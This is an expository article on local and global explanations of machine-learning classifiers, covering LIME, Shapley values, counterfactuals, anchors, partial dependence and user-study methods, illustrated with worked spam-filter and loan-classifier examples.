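# Local and global explanations of classifiers: how they differ and what users learn from them

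## What local and global explanations are

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. For example, it may mark an email as spam or predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers usually train a classifier on records of past cases, and the result is often too complicated for anyone, even its developers, to understand by reading it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make such models understandable to people. Most of its methods produce either local or global explanations. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why the classifier flagged a particular email. A global explanation covers the classifier's general behaviour, such as how it distinguishes spam from other mail. Someone who has read only one kind may learn very little of what the other contains, which matters when classifiers help to decide on jobs, diagnoses or prison sentences.

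### From features to a decision

A classifier takes in features, the recorded facts about a case, and computes a score from them, typically between 0 and 1. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) trained a fairly typical classifier on the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its features were race, age band, degree of the charge, number of prior convictions and whether the person had a juvenile conviction. Its score was the probability that the person would reoffend, and its decision was yes or no.

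A simple example is an invented spam filter with two features: the number of links in a message, and whether the sender is in the user's address book. A message from a known sender scores 0.05, however many links it has. A message from a stranger scores 0.1 plus 0.2 for each link, up to a maximum of 1. The filter flags anything that scores 0.5 or more, which means any message from a stranger with at least two links.

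Suppose the filter gives a message with four links from a known sender a score of 0.05 and lets it through. A local explanation would be that the sender is in the address book, and that the filter would otherwise have flagged the message for its four links. A global explanation would be that the filter flags messages with two or more links from senders outside the address book.

### The formal definition

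*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, distinguishes local from global explanations by their scope, which is the set of inputs for which an explanation is supposed to hold. A local explanation is supposed to hold near one input or a group of inputs, while a global explanation is supposed to hold for every valid input.

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, turn this into mathematics. Let f be the classifier and T some simpler model that imitates it. Two quantities matter:

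- the error L(T, f, A), which measures how badly T imitates f on a region A of the possible inputs;
- the complexity Ω(T), for instance the number of rules in T or the depth of a decision tree.

A model T is an explanation of a classifier f on a set of inputs A if its error on A is within a tolerance ε of the lowest error that any candidate model reaches there, and its complexity is at most κ. For a global explanation, A is the set of inputs on which people intend to use the classifier. For a local explanation, A is the ball of inputs within a distance r of the input in question. A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one and shown in its place. By this definition, both kinds of explanation are surrogates, and they differ only in which inputs they have to cover.

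The definition compares a rule's error with the lowest error among the candidate rules, not with zero, so whether a rule counts as an explanation depends on the other candidates. Suppose the spam filter handles 1,000 messages, of which 400 have two or more links, and 100 of those 400 come from known senders. The rule "flag strangers with two or more links" reproduces every decision. A reader who wants only one condition might get "flag anything with two or more links", which is wrong about the 100 messages from known senders and so agrees with the filter 90% of the time. If two-condition rules are among the candidates, the lowest error is zero, and the shorter rule counts as an explanation only if ε allows a 10% error. If the candidates are all one-condition rules and none does better, the shorter rule counts even if ε is zero. Calling a rule an explanation in this sense therefore guarantees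 little unless its error is also reported.

The explanation also depends on the radius. If adding or removing a link counts as a distance of 1, and changing from a known sender to a stranger counts as 3, then a ball of radius 2 around the four-link message contains only messages from known senders. These all score 0.05, so the natural explanation is that the number of links makes no difference. A ball of radius 3 also contains a message with the same four links from a stranger, which scores 0.9, so the explanation becomes whether the sender is in the address book. Both explanations are correct for their own region, and the definition doesn't specify which radius to choose.

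Since r can grow until the ball covers everything, scope is a matter of degree. Many useful explanations fall between local and global, such as "among messages from strangers, only the number of links matters". Researchers also combine explanations of single cases into broader ones. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how Ibrahim and colleagues clustered explanations of individual outputs in 2019 to get explanations for sub-populations. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy* describes similar work from the same year by Lapuschkin and colleagues, who used feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for how much it moved the output. They drew the attributions as heatmaps and clustered them to find patterns in the model's behaviour across many inputs. Whether to call an explanation of a large group local or global seems mostly a matter of taste, provided the reader knows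 which group it covers.

### Format, readability and faithfulness

An explanation's scope is separate from its other properties, such as its format, though people often confuse them, partly because certain combinations are so common. Most visual methods are local, for example, and methods that extract rules usually give global approximations. But either scope can come in different formats, and the same format can serve both. Fossemò and colleagues used the same type of logical rules to imitate neural networks that had learned people's taste in recipes, once for the networks' overall behaviour and once around particular pairs of recipes. Dodge and colleagues had two global styles, one based on the influence of features and the other on demographic groups. They also had two local styles, one that points to similar cases in the data and one that states what would have changed the prediction,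 such as a different race. An experiment that compares a global chart with a local sentence therefore changes both scope and format, and its result may have little to do with scope.

Some models are simple enough to read directly and need no surrogate, while others need an explanation constructed afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which accompanies the AIX360 software toolkit, treats this distinction as separate from the one between local and global explanations. It also mentions an in-between case, a model that generates a local explanation with each output even though nobody can read the model itself. Dodge and colleagues' classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up one weight per feature and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone with the list of weights has the whole model, but Dodge and colleagues still produced local explanations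 because the list doesn't immediately show how close one defendant was to the other decision.

Faithfulness, which some writers, including Fossemò and colleagues, call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. A global surrogate can be faithful on average and still be wrong about the case in front of the reader. For example, the 90% rule for the spam filter implies that the four-link message from a known sender is flagged because of its links, but the filter lets it through. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* notes that any global surrogate also implicitly explains each individual output, and that these implied explanations may be inaccurate.

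In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) split faithfulness into soundness and completeness, terms they borrowed from logic. Soundness is the extent to which each component of an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"). Completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes ("the whole truth"). Explaining a model with a simpler one reduces soundness, and leaving out part of the reasoning reduces completeness.

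The researchers tested combinations of soundness and completeness on 17 people without a computer science background, who listened to songs a program had recommended and read explanations on paper. The program found listeners with similar taste, then chose songs by the votes of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations described those trees. Less sound ones described a single tree trained to copy the votes of the hundred, and the least sound described a tree with only one feature. To vary completeness, the researchers showed 5, 10 or all 15 of the similar listeners. The upper levels also showed how certain the program was, and the top level included a chart of the whole process. The researchers scored each participant's understanding by counting correct statements about the program and subtracting incorrect ones.

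Kulesza and colleagues expected the middling explanations to do best. Most people who got those scored near the bottom, while the group with the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the top four scores and was the only group to describe the selection process correctly. The researchers concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. With about four people in each group, this is weak evidence, but it does count against the assumption that lay readers need simplified explanations.

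Completeness differs from scope, though they overlap somewhat because an explanation of one output leaves most of the system undescribed. An explanation of a single song can list all 15 of the listeners behind it or only five, but its scope is one song either way. The term is also used inconsistently. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) defines completeness as how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour, which is closer to what Kulesza and colleagues call soundness.

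### From expert systems to LIME

The distinction is older than black-box machine learning models. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infectious diseases, used if-then rules that its developers had collected from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter that Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, describes how doctors could question the program. A doctor could ask how it decides that an organism might be streptococcus, which is a question about the rules in general. A doctor could also ask how it had concluded that ORGANISM-1 was E. coli, and MYCIN would list the rules it had applied in that consultation. To distinguish the two kinds of question, MYCIN required a question about a particular consultation to name its subject, such as ORGANISM-1.

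For some general questions, MYCIN summarised the rules instead of just printing them. When asked about the bacterium Pseudomonas aeruginosa, it replied that the relevant rules generally use the site of the culture, the gram stain and the shape of the organism, and it offered five rules to inspect. This is recognisably a global explanation, but Scott and colleagues expected most questions to be about particular decisions. Both of the doctor's questions above begin with "how", so the common shorthand that local explanations answer "why" and global ones answer "how" doesn't fit MYCIN.

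Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, objected that such explanations served the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users, because they were little more than a trace of the problem-solving steps. Their own program, REX, separated explaining from reasoning. It took clues from what the expert system had done and built an account from textbook knowledge of the subject. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, point out that such an account can include arguments the system didn't use to reach its answer. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, Wick and Thompson were willing to give up some soundness so that users would understand.

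Wick and Thompson also discussed explanations as global or local. According to Dodge and colleagues' summary, new users may need a global explanation of how a system works, and later tend to rely on justifications of what it did in particular cases. This claim is plausible and can be tested.

A neural network has no expert-written rules to print, so LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, fits a linear regression to the model's behaviour near one input. Its objective adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of unfaithfulness near that input, and Fossemò and colleagues' definition generalises this objective. The regression serves as the source of explanations, as MYCIN's own rules did. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) observed that recent research seemed to concentrate on local justifications and that few studies had compared the benefits of the two kinds.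 One exception it cites is a 2020 study by Alam, in which local justifications improved people's immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgments of how well they understood. These results fit the division between using a system and learning it, but satisfaction and self-judged understanding are opinions and don't show that anyone could predict what the system would do next.

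### Who asks for which

Developers need both local and global explanations, which suggests that global explanations are not only for beginners. Lacave and Diez say that displaying a system's whole knowledge base helps experts build and debug it, and that following its reasoning on a case helps them find the piece of knowledge that is wrong. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) also recommends local explanations for edge cases and for debugging data.

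An auditor who suspects bias is usually looking for a pattern across many cases, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* suggests using global explanations to diagnose such bias quickly. These explanations may be difficult to get. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) relay the computer scientist Ed Felten's point that the algorithms behind some loan, hiring and sentencing decisions are legally secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to identify their biases.

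People who use a model to help make decisions ask a wider mix of questions. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the model. The clinician or road-safety manager who receives the list wants to know why one variable outranks another (a global question), how the prediction would change under an intervention they could carry out (usually a local question), and whether the data are reliable in all conditions, which neither kind of explanation covers.

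A rejected applicant presumably wants to know why she was rejected. The 2018 survey reports, only as a belief, that local explanations overwhelm novices less, and Kulesza and colleagues' listeners give a small reason to doubt that shorter explanations are always easier on users. The law doesn't clearly settle which kind of explanation an applicant should get. As Dodge and colleagues paraphrase the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations must give affected individuals meaningful information about the logic behind a system's outputs. An applicant could take that to mean the reasons for her own rejection, while a bank could take it to mean a general description of its scoring procedure.

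## One loan classifier explained both ways

A rejected applicant and her bank may want different explanations of the same decision. A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how much those explanations can differ. Suppose a bank scores applicants on two yes/no features, high income (I) and an existing loan (E), and approves anyone who scores at least 0.75. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have an existing loan, and the two features are independent, so the four possible combinations are equally common.

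| Applicant (I, E) | Income | Existing loan | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | High | Yes | 0.9 | Approved |
| (1,0) | High | No | 0.7 | Rejected |
| (0,1) | Low | Yes | 0.2 | Rejected |
| (0,0) | Low | No | 0.4 | Rejected |

An existing loan adds 0.2 to the score of an applicant with a high income, perhaps because it shows a record of repayment, but subtracts 0.2 from the score of an applicant with a low income, perhaps because a second loan would be hard for them to repay. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one feature depends on another. Neither "existing loans help" nor "existing loans hurt" is therefore true of this classifier in general.

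The table is a perfect global explanation. With 30 yes/no features instead of two, it would have over a billion rows, so any explanation that people can read has to leave something out. The methods below differ mostly in what they leave out, and therefore in which false belief a reader is likely to form.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by redescribing the input in terms people understand, whatever the classifier itself works on. A text becomes a list of words that are present or absent, and a photograph becomes a set of patches that are visible or greyed out. LIME then takes four steps:

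1. It makes N altered copies of the input by switching off random components.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the scores.
3. It weights each copy by how close it is to the original.
4. It selects at most K components and fits a weighted linear regression to the scores using only those.

The regression's coefficients are the explanation. LIME finds the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). Here L is the squared difference between the classifier f and the model g, weighted by π and summed over the copies. Each copy's weight π is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω is infinite for any g with more than K components, which limits the explanation to K components.

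LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier, and its running time doesn't depend on the size of the training data. In 2016, explaining one output of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they knew which features each one used, at most ten for any input. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features.

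For the loan classifier, a simplified LIME can use each of the four applicants once. To explain the approval of (1,1), it gives that applicant a weight of 1, each applicant who differs in one feature a weight of w, and (0,0), who differs in both, a weight of w². LIME's formula produces these weights if D is straight-line distance. At w = 0.25 (σ of about 0.85), the regression's coefficients are 0.62 for high income and 0.12 for an existing loan. The applicant would learn that both features counted in her favour, and that her income counted about five times as much as her existing loan.

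The same calculation for (0,1) gives the existing loan a coefficient of −0.12, so existing loans don't help applicants in general, though a reader of the first explanation could easily conclude that they do. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) describes the same problem with a classifier that judges whether a sentence is positive. LIME's explanation of a sentence containing "not bad" gave the word "not" a positive influence, and a reader who applied this to a sentence containing "not good" would be wrong.

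The explanation also contains a less obvious error for the applicant it covers. The regression fits the four scores only approximately, and it gives (1,1) a score of 0.884 instead of 0.9. Subtracting 0.12 for the existing loan leaves 0.764, which is still above the threshold, so she might believe that the bank would have approved her without it. The bank would actually have scored her 0.7 and rejected her. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that a linear explanation may be unfaithful when the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating the faithfulness on the altered copies and showing the user the estimate. That would help here only if the user knew how large an error could change the decision.

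### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their attributions from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and the average score, which is 0.55 for the loan classifier. The method is called SHAP, and its formula for feature i is:

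φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every set S that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the expected score of an applicant when only the features in S are known. The factorials weight the terms so that the sum equals the average contribution of feature i over every possible order of adding the features.

Two features can be revealed in two orders. For (1,1), the expected score is 0.55 with nothing known, 0.8 with only the high income known, 0.55 with only the existing loan known, and 0.9 with both known. Income adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is +0.30. The loan adds nothing if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its value is +0.05. The two values add up to the difference between 0.55 and 0.9. For (0,1), the values are −0.30 and −0.05,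 which add up to the drop from 0.55 to 0.2.

Lundberg and Lee argue for this formula on the grounds that it is the only additive one with three properties. The attributions must add up to the actual score (local accuracy), which the LIME regression's 0.884 did not match. An absent feature must get zero (missingness). If the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall (consistency).

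They also proved that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if a particular set of weights replaces Ribeiro and colleagues' kernel and absent features are treated as unknown. With two features, these weights force the regression to match 0.55 and 0.9 exactly and to fit the other two expected scores as closely as it can. Income alone accounts for 0.25 of the 0.35 to be explained, and the loan alone accounts for none of it. The regression splits the remaining 0.10 equally, which again gives +0.30 for income and +0.05 for the loan.

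The result is unique only once somebody has decided what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method depends on choices of this kind and that researchers should report them. The loan classifier bears this out. Instead of averaging over all applicants, the bank could explain the approval of (1,1) by comparison with one reference applicant:

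- compared with (0,0), income gets +0.5 and the existing loan gets 0;
- compared with (1,0), income gets 0 and the existing loan gets +0.2;
- compared with (0,1), income gets +0.7 and the existing loan gets 0.

All of these are correct Shapley values for the same output. The values +0.30 and +0.05 are their average, counting (1,1) itself as a fourth reference that contributes zero to both.

When features are correlated, Shapley values also depend on whether an unknown feature is filled in from all applicants (the interventional version) or only from those who share the known features (the conditional version). Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only if the features are independent, as they are in the example. If instead 80% of high earners had an existing loan and 80% of low earners had none, the loan's Shapley value for (1,1) would be 0.02 in the interventional version and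 0.095 in the conditional version, with the classifier's four scores unchanged. A reader who saw only the chart could not tell which version it used.

Such differences are common outside toy examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

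A Shapley chart for (1,1) could easily lead a reader to believe, wrongly, that the existing loan hardly mattered. Subtracting the loan's 0.05 from 0.9 leaves 0.85, a comfortable approval, but the real score without the loan is 0.7. The results differ because a Shapley value averages over situations in which other features are unknown, even though this applicant's other features are known. This seems to me the easiest mistake to make, because the numbers add up so neatly.

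### Counterfactuals and anchors

A counterfactual explanation avoids this mistake because it describes a specific change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have approved it if her income had been £45,000. They wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without requiring anyone to understand the model's internals.

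To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an input x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the desired score and d is the distance from the real input x. It raises λ until the score f(x′) is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps explanations short.

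In the loan example, the bank would approve applicant (1,0) if they also had an existing loan, and applicant (0,1) if they also had a high income. The counterfactual for (0,0) has to change both features, because an existing loan alone would lower that applicant's score to 0.2 and a high income alone would raise it only to 0.7.

The counterfactual for (1,0) is true and useful to that applicant, but it would be bad advice for the applicant at (0,0), who might reasonably generalise from it and take out a loan. The counterfactual for (0,1) mentions only income, so that applicant may conclude that the existing loan played no part, even though a high income without the loan would also have led to a rejection.

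Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For each of five students, they then computed a counterfactual, a set of changes to the student's data that would have produced an average prediction. The counterfactuals for the two black students included being white, while those for the three white students changed only the exam score. They warn that someone who saw only a white student's explanation could wrongly conclude that race did not matter to the model. The counterfactuals also depended on how distance was measured, and with an unscaled measure some included impossible grade averages such as 8.4 and −1.6.

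Anchors instead describe what would keep the decision the same. An anchor is a rule that holds for the input and nearly guarantees the output. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule, and its precision is the share of those inputs that get the same output. In their 2018 examples, Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95 and looked for the anchor with the greatest coverage.

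Checking every possible rule would take far too long, so the basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the candidate with the highest estimated precision. It estimates precision by sampling, and uses most of its samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It stops once the rule is precise enough with probability at least 1 − δ. *MAnchors* (2025) uses the same criterion and aims to speed up the search by storing and reusing rules.

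For (1,1), high income alone has a precision of only 0.5, so the anchor needs both features and covers a quarter of applicants. For (1,0), "no existing loan" guarantees rejection and covers half of applicants. For (0,1), "low income" also guarantees rejection and covers half. Either rule works for (0,0), so two people with identical applications could get different but correct explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues argue that anchors have a clear scope, since a reader can check whether a rule applies to a new case. This is an advantage over LIME. But even if a rule guarantees rejection, an applicant who stops meeting it may still be rejected. If (0,0) gets the anchor "no existing loan", the natural response is again to take out a loan. An anchor for the decision also leaves out the score, so it doesn't show that income raises the score from 0.4 to 0.7 among people without an existing loan.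 A manager reviewing near misses would want to know that.

Anchors for real lending data look similar. For a classifier made of 400 decision trees, one anchor for a bad loan was a credit score of 649 or less. An anchor for a good loan combined a credit score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Each rule covers only part of the data and is not a lending policy.

### Global explanations of the same classifier

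A partial dependence plot shows the average score at each value of a feature. To compute each point, we give every applicant the same value of that feature, leave their other features unchanged and average the scores. For income, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.8. The plot for an existing loan is flat, with an average of 0.55 whether or not applicants have one.

Having an existing loan decides the outcome for every high earner. The line is still flat because an increase of 0.2 for half the applicants cancels a decrease of 0.2 for the other half. A reader would naturally but wrongly take the flat line to mean that the classifier ignores existing loans.

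Permutation importance doesn't have this problem. It shuffles one feature's values among the applicants and measures how much worse the classifier performs, usually by its loss of accuracy. The example has no record of who repaid, so we can count changed decisions instead. Shuffling the existing loans gives half the applicants a different value on average. This changes the decision only for those with a high income, so on average 25% of decisions change. Shuffling income also changes 25%, because income affects the decision only for applicants with an existing loan.

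The features matter equally for decisions, as these equal bars would suggest, but not for the score. Shuffling income moves the score by 0.25 on average, and shuffling existing loans moves it by 0.10. The bars also don't show direction, so a reader could wrongly assume that an existing loan always helps or always hurts.

Both charts are correct, even though the partial dependence chart shows no effect for existing loans and the permutation importance chart shows an effect as large as income's. Partial dependence averages scores, so opposite effects cancel, while permutation importance counts changes in either direction.

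A global surrogate for the classifier could be additive, with a fixed number of points for each feature. The additive model that best fits the scores gives 0.3 to everyone, adds 0.5 for a high income and adds nothing for an existing loan, so it scores applicants 0.8 or 0.3 by income alone. It accounts for 86% of the variance in the scores and is never wrong by more than 0.1, but it matches only 75% of the decisions because it approves (1,0), which the classifier rejects. A user who relied on it would wrongly believe that a high income is enough for approval.

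The surrogate's mistakes don't come from its additive form, because a different additive model reproduces every decision. That model gives one point for a high income and one for an existing loan, and approves applicants with two points. But it ignores the classifier's scores, so a reader would wrongly believe that an existing loan brings a low earner closer to approval. Which surrogate is better depends on whether the reader cares about scores or decisions, and a display that reports only "86% of variance explained" omits this distinction.

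In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues make a related objection to global surrogates, that readers can't tell where the simple model is faithful to the classifier. With only two features, a reader can look up the case the surrogate gets wrong, but that isn't practical for a larger classifier, such as one that detects fake hotel reviews.

### From local to global by widening the neighbourhood

In the simplified LIME for (1,1), the weight w sets how much the other applicants count. Raising w has much the same effect as widening the radius in Fossemò and colleagues' definition.

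With these weights, the coefficient for an existing loan is a weighted average of its effects on the two income groups, +0.2 for high earners (weight 1) and −0.2 for low earners (weight w). It equals 0.2(1 − w)/(1 + w). The income coefficient is likewise an average of the effect of income with an existing loan (0.7) and without one (0.3).

| Weight w | Coefficient of high income | Coefficient of existing loan |
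|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

When w is close to zero, each coefficient is the amount the classifier's output for (1,1) would fall if only that feature changed. When w is 1, all four applicants count equally and the regression is the additive global surrogate, in which existing loans have a coefficient of zero. Values of w in between give a mixture of the two, and the usual bar chart of coefficients doesn't show which w was used. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that features can be important globally and unimportant locally, or the other way round. Here, existing loans go from important to unimportant as the neighbourhood grows.

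The direction can also reverse. Wachter and colleagues drew straight-line approximations to a wavy score curve, all centred on the same point but fitted over different ranges. Some lines rose and others fell. They then supposed that someone wanted to lower the score to −10. The line fitted over the narrowest range implied that an input of −2.5 would achieve this, but the real score there was 91.5. A counterfactual search found that an input of 2.15 worked. They concede that the question they chose favours counterfactuals, which would not help someone who wanted to know the slope.

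### Building global explanations from local ones

If one local explanation is too narrow, a person could look at several. SP-LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, selects B explanations, where B is the number the person has time to read, and is designed to cover the features that matter most.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every input and puts the absolute values of the coefficients in a table with one row per input. A feature's importance is the square root of its column total. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. SP-LIME therefore repeatedly adds the explanation that increases coverage most. This greedy procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

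SP-LIME does badly on the loan classifier. At w = 0.25, LIME's explanation for every applicant includes both features, so the first explanation SP-LIME picks already covers them. A second adds no coverage, so SP-LIME does not favor one in which an existing loan has the opposite effect. A reader with time for two explanations might see those for (1,1) and (1,0) and become more confident that existing loans help.

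SP-LIME did much better in the setting for which Ribeiro and colleagues designed it. They trained two classifiers to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. One relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always atheist ones. It scored 94.0% on the standard test but 57.3% on new web pages. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many such clues, scored 88.6% on the standard test and 69.0% on the web pages. In each condition, 100 people recruited online saw explanations for six documents and chose the classifier they thought would work better in the real world. Most chose correctly, and they did considerably better with SP-LIME's selection than with random documents. A clue like "Posting" favors the same class almost everywhere, unlike the existing loan, so a few examples are enough to reveal it.

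Another of their experiments relied on the same kind of generalisation. They deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible feature and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, but a second look alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 12 to 25.

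Shapley values are easier to combine, because they all use the same units and add up to the score. The most common summary averages each feature's absolute values over all inputs. For the loan classifier, income's values are +0.30, +0.20, −0.30 and −0.20, and the existing loan feature's are +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, in the order of the first table. The averages are therefore 0.25 and 0.05. A reader would learn that income matters five times as much as an existing loan, but not whether either feature raises or lowers the score. Averaging the signed values would be worse, because both averages would be zero.

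*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends using the individual values as well. It introduced TreeExplainer, a fast and exact way to compute Shapley values for models made of decision trees, and used it to build global explanations of medical models that keep the detail of each local explanation. On a plot of the Shapley values for the existing loan, applicants with a loan would appear at both +0.05 and −0.05. Colouring the points by income would then show the interaction, which the average, the partial dependence plot and the additive surrogate do not show. However, the reader has to interpret a cloud of points instead of two bars and, with dozens of features, has to know which one to colour by.

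### When global explanations are easier to compute

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) proves that, for some kinds of explanation, a global explanation is easier to compute than a local one, even though it covers more.

A sufficient reason is a set of features that settles the decision, much like an anchor. Locally, a set is sufficient for one applicant if a random applicant with the same values for those features gets the same decision with probability at least δ. Globally, the average of this probability over all applicants must reach δ, using the same set of features for everyone. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) similarly averages anchors' precision over all inputs to get a global score, but each input has its own anchor.

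In the local version, fixing another feature can make the decision harder to predict. The bank rejected (1,0), for example. A random applicant has a 75% chance of rejection, but a random applicant with a high income, like (1,0), has only a 50% chance. Fixing the absence of an existing loan as well raises the probability to 100%. The global average doesn't have this problem. It is 0.625 with nothing fixed, 0.75 with either feature fixed and 1 with both, and Bassan and colleagues proved that it never falls as features are added, whatever the classifier.

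This affects the search for a short explanation. A program can start with all the features and drop one at a time, as long as the probability stays above δ. For a global explanation, once no single feature can be dropped, no larger group can be either, so the program can stop. For a local one, dropping one feature might push the probability below δ while dropping several would bring it back up, and ruling this out may mean checking an enormous number of combinations.

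The consequences hold for very different models:

- For a decision tree with independent features, a program can find a global sufficient reason with no feature to spare in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The local version is NP-hard.
- For neural networks and tree ensembles, the same contrast holds if the average runs over a fixed dataset.
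- Finding the smallest possible reason is harder still. With independent features and a fixed dataset, a greedy search gets within a guaranteed factor of the smallest global one, while no efficient method can guarantee any such factor for local ones unless P = NP.

Bassan and colleagues prove similar results for contrastive reasons, which are sets of features that would alter the decision if changed. Their global measure is the average chance that redrawing those features changes the outcome. For one feature of the loan classifier, this chance is the 25% from the shuffling test, so permutation importance is a simple case of the same idea.

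Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, point out a weakness in the results for fixed datasets. When there are many features, any dataset contains a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so an explanation fitted to it may miss interactions between features. Greedy searches have trouble with interactions even when the dataset covers every input. Suppose a classifier approves people who have exactly one of two features. Fixing either feature alone makes the decision no more predictable, so a search that adds one feature at a time ranks it no higher than an irrelevant one.

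Their alternative breaks the classifier into components that each depend on a combination of features, then estimates the large components by querying the classifier on inputs it selects. It assumes that features are independent and that every combination of values is possible. With high probability, it finds a set of at most k features whose average predictive power is within a chosen margin of the best. Its running time grows steeply with k but only polynomially with the total number of features, so the method suits short explanations. In tests on neural networks, it found the best set more often than a greedy method, especially for larger k.

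In practice, a bank may not be able to compute global explanations faster than local ones. The hardness results apply only to explanations with provable guarantees, and LIME takes seconds because its explanations come with very few guarantees. Other global explanations can be slow to compute. Fossemò and colleagues had to compress their recipe data because their rule learner's running time grew exponentially with the size of the dataset.

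The explanations that Bassan and colleagues make tractable also convey rather little. Koriche and Bounia distinguish them from surrogates, because a global sufficient reason only lists features that together determine the classifier's outputs. For the loan classifier at δ = 1, those features are income and existing loan, which the bank's customers could have guessed from the application form. Income alone qualifies at δ = 0.75, but that figure is an average of 1 for low earners, whose income settles the decision, and 0.5 for high earners, whose income leaves either decision equally likely. A high earner who read only the average would think she knew much more about her chances than she did.

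## How understanding, confidence, workload and reliance are measured

Researchers can use arithmetic to work out which false beliefs an explanation could encourage, but they have to test people to find out which ones readers actually form. They measure how well readers understand a model, how confident they are, how hard they have to work and whether they follow the model's advice. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another, so an experiment's result depends a good deal on what the researchers measure.

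### Testing understanding

The usual test is simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output on a new input. Three tasks are common, all of which grew out of a 2017 proposal by Doshi-Velez and Kim:

- In forward simulation, the person sees an input and predicts the output.
- In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, with or without an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered version of the input.
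- In an editing task, the person changes an input so that the model's output changes.

In a counterfactual simulation with the loan classifier, an experimenter might show a reader LIME's explanation of the approved applicant and ask what the bank would decide if she had no loan. A reader who relied on the coefficients would wrongly predict approval. In forward simulation, the experimenter would ask about a different applicant, and in an editing task, the reader would have to turn a rejection into an approval. Editing is the most demanding of these because the reader has to come up with the change. It is also the hardest to run on a large scale, though a later experiment with fake hotel reviews used it.

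The choice of task affects how local and global explanations compare. A counterfactual test uses inputs close to the explained one, where a local explanation ought to help. A forward test on unrelated inputs requires general knowledge of the model, which a global explanation is meant to supply.

In the original version of forward simulation, people saw an explanation of the output they had to predict, which can give the answer away. LIME's display usually includes the predicted probability, and Shapley values add up to the score, so a person can answer correctly by reading the probability or adding the values, without understanding the model. Researchers therefore withhold explanations at test time, or at least explain different inputs from the ones they ask about.

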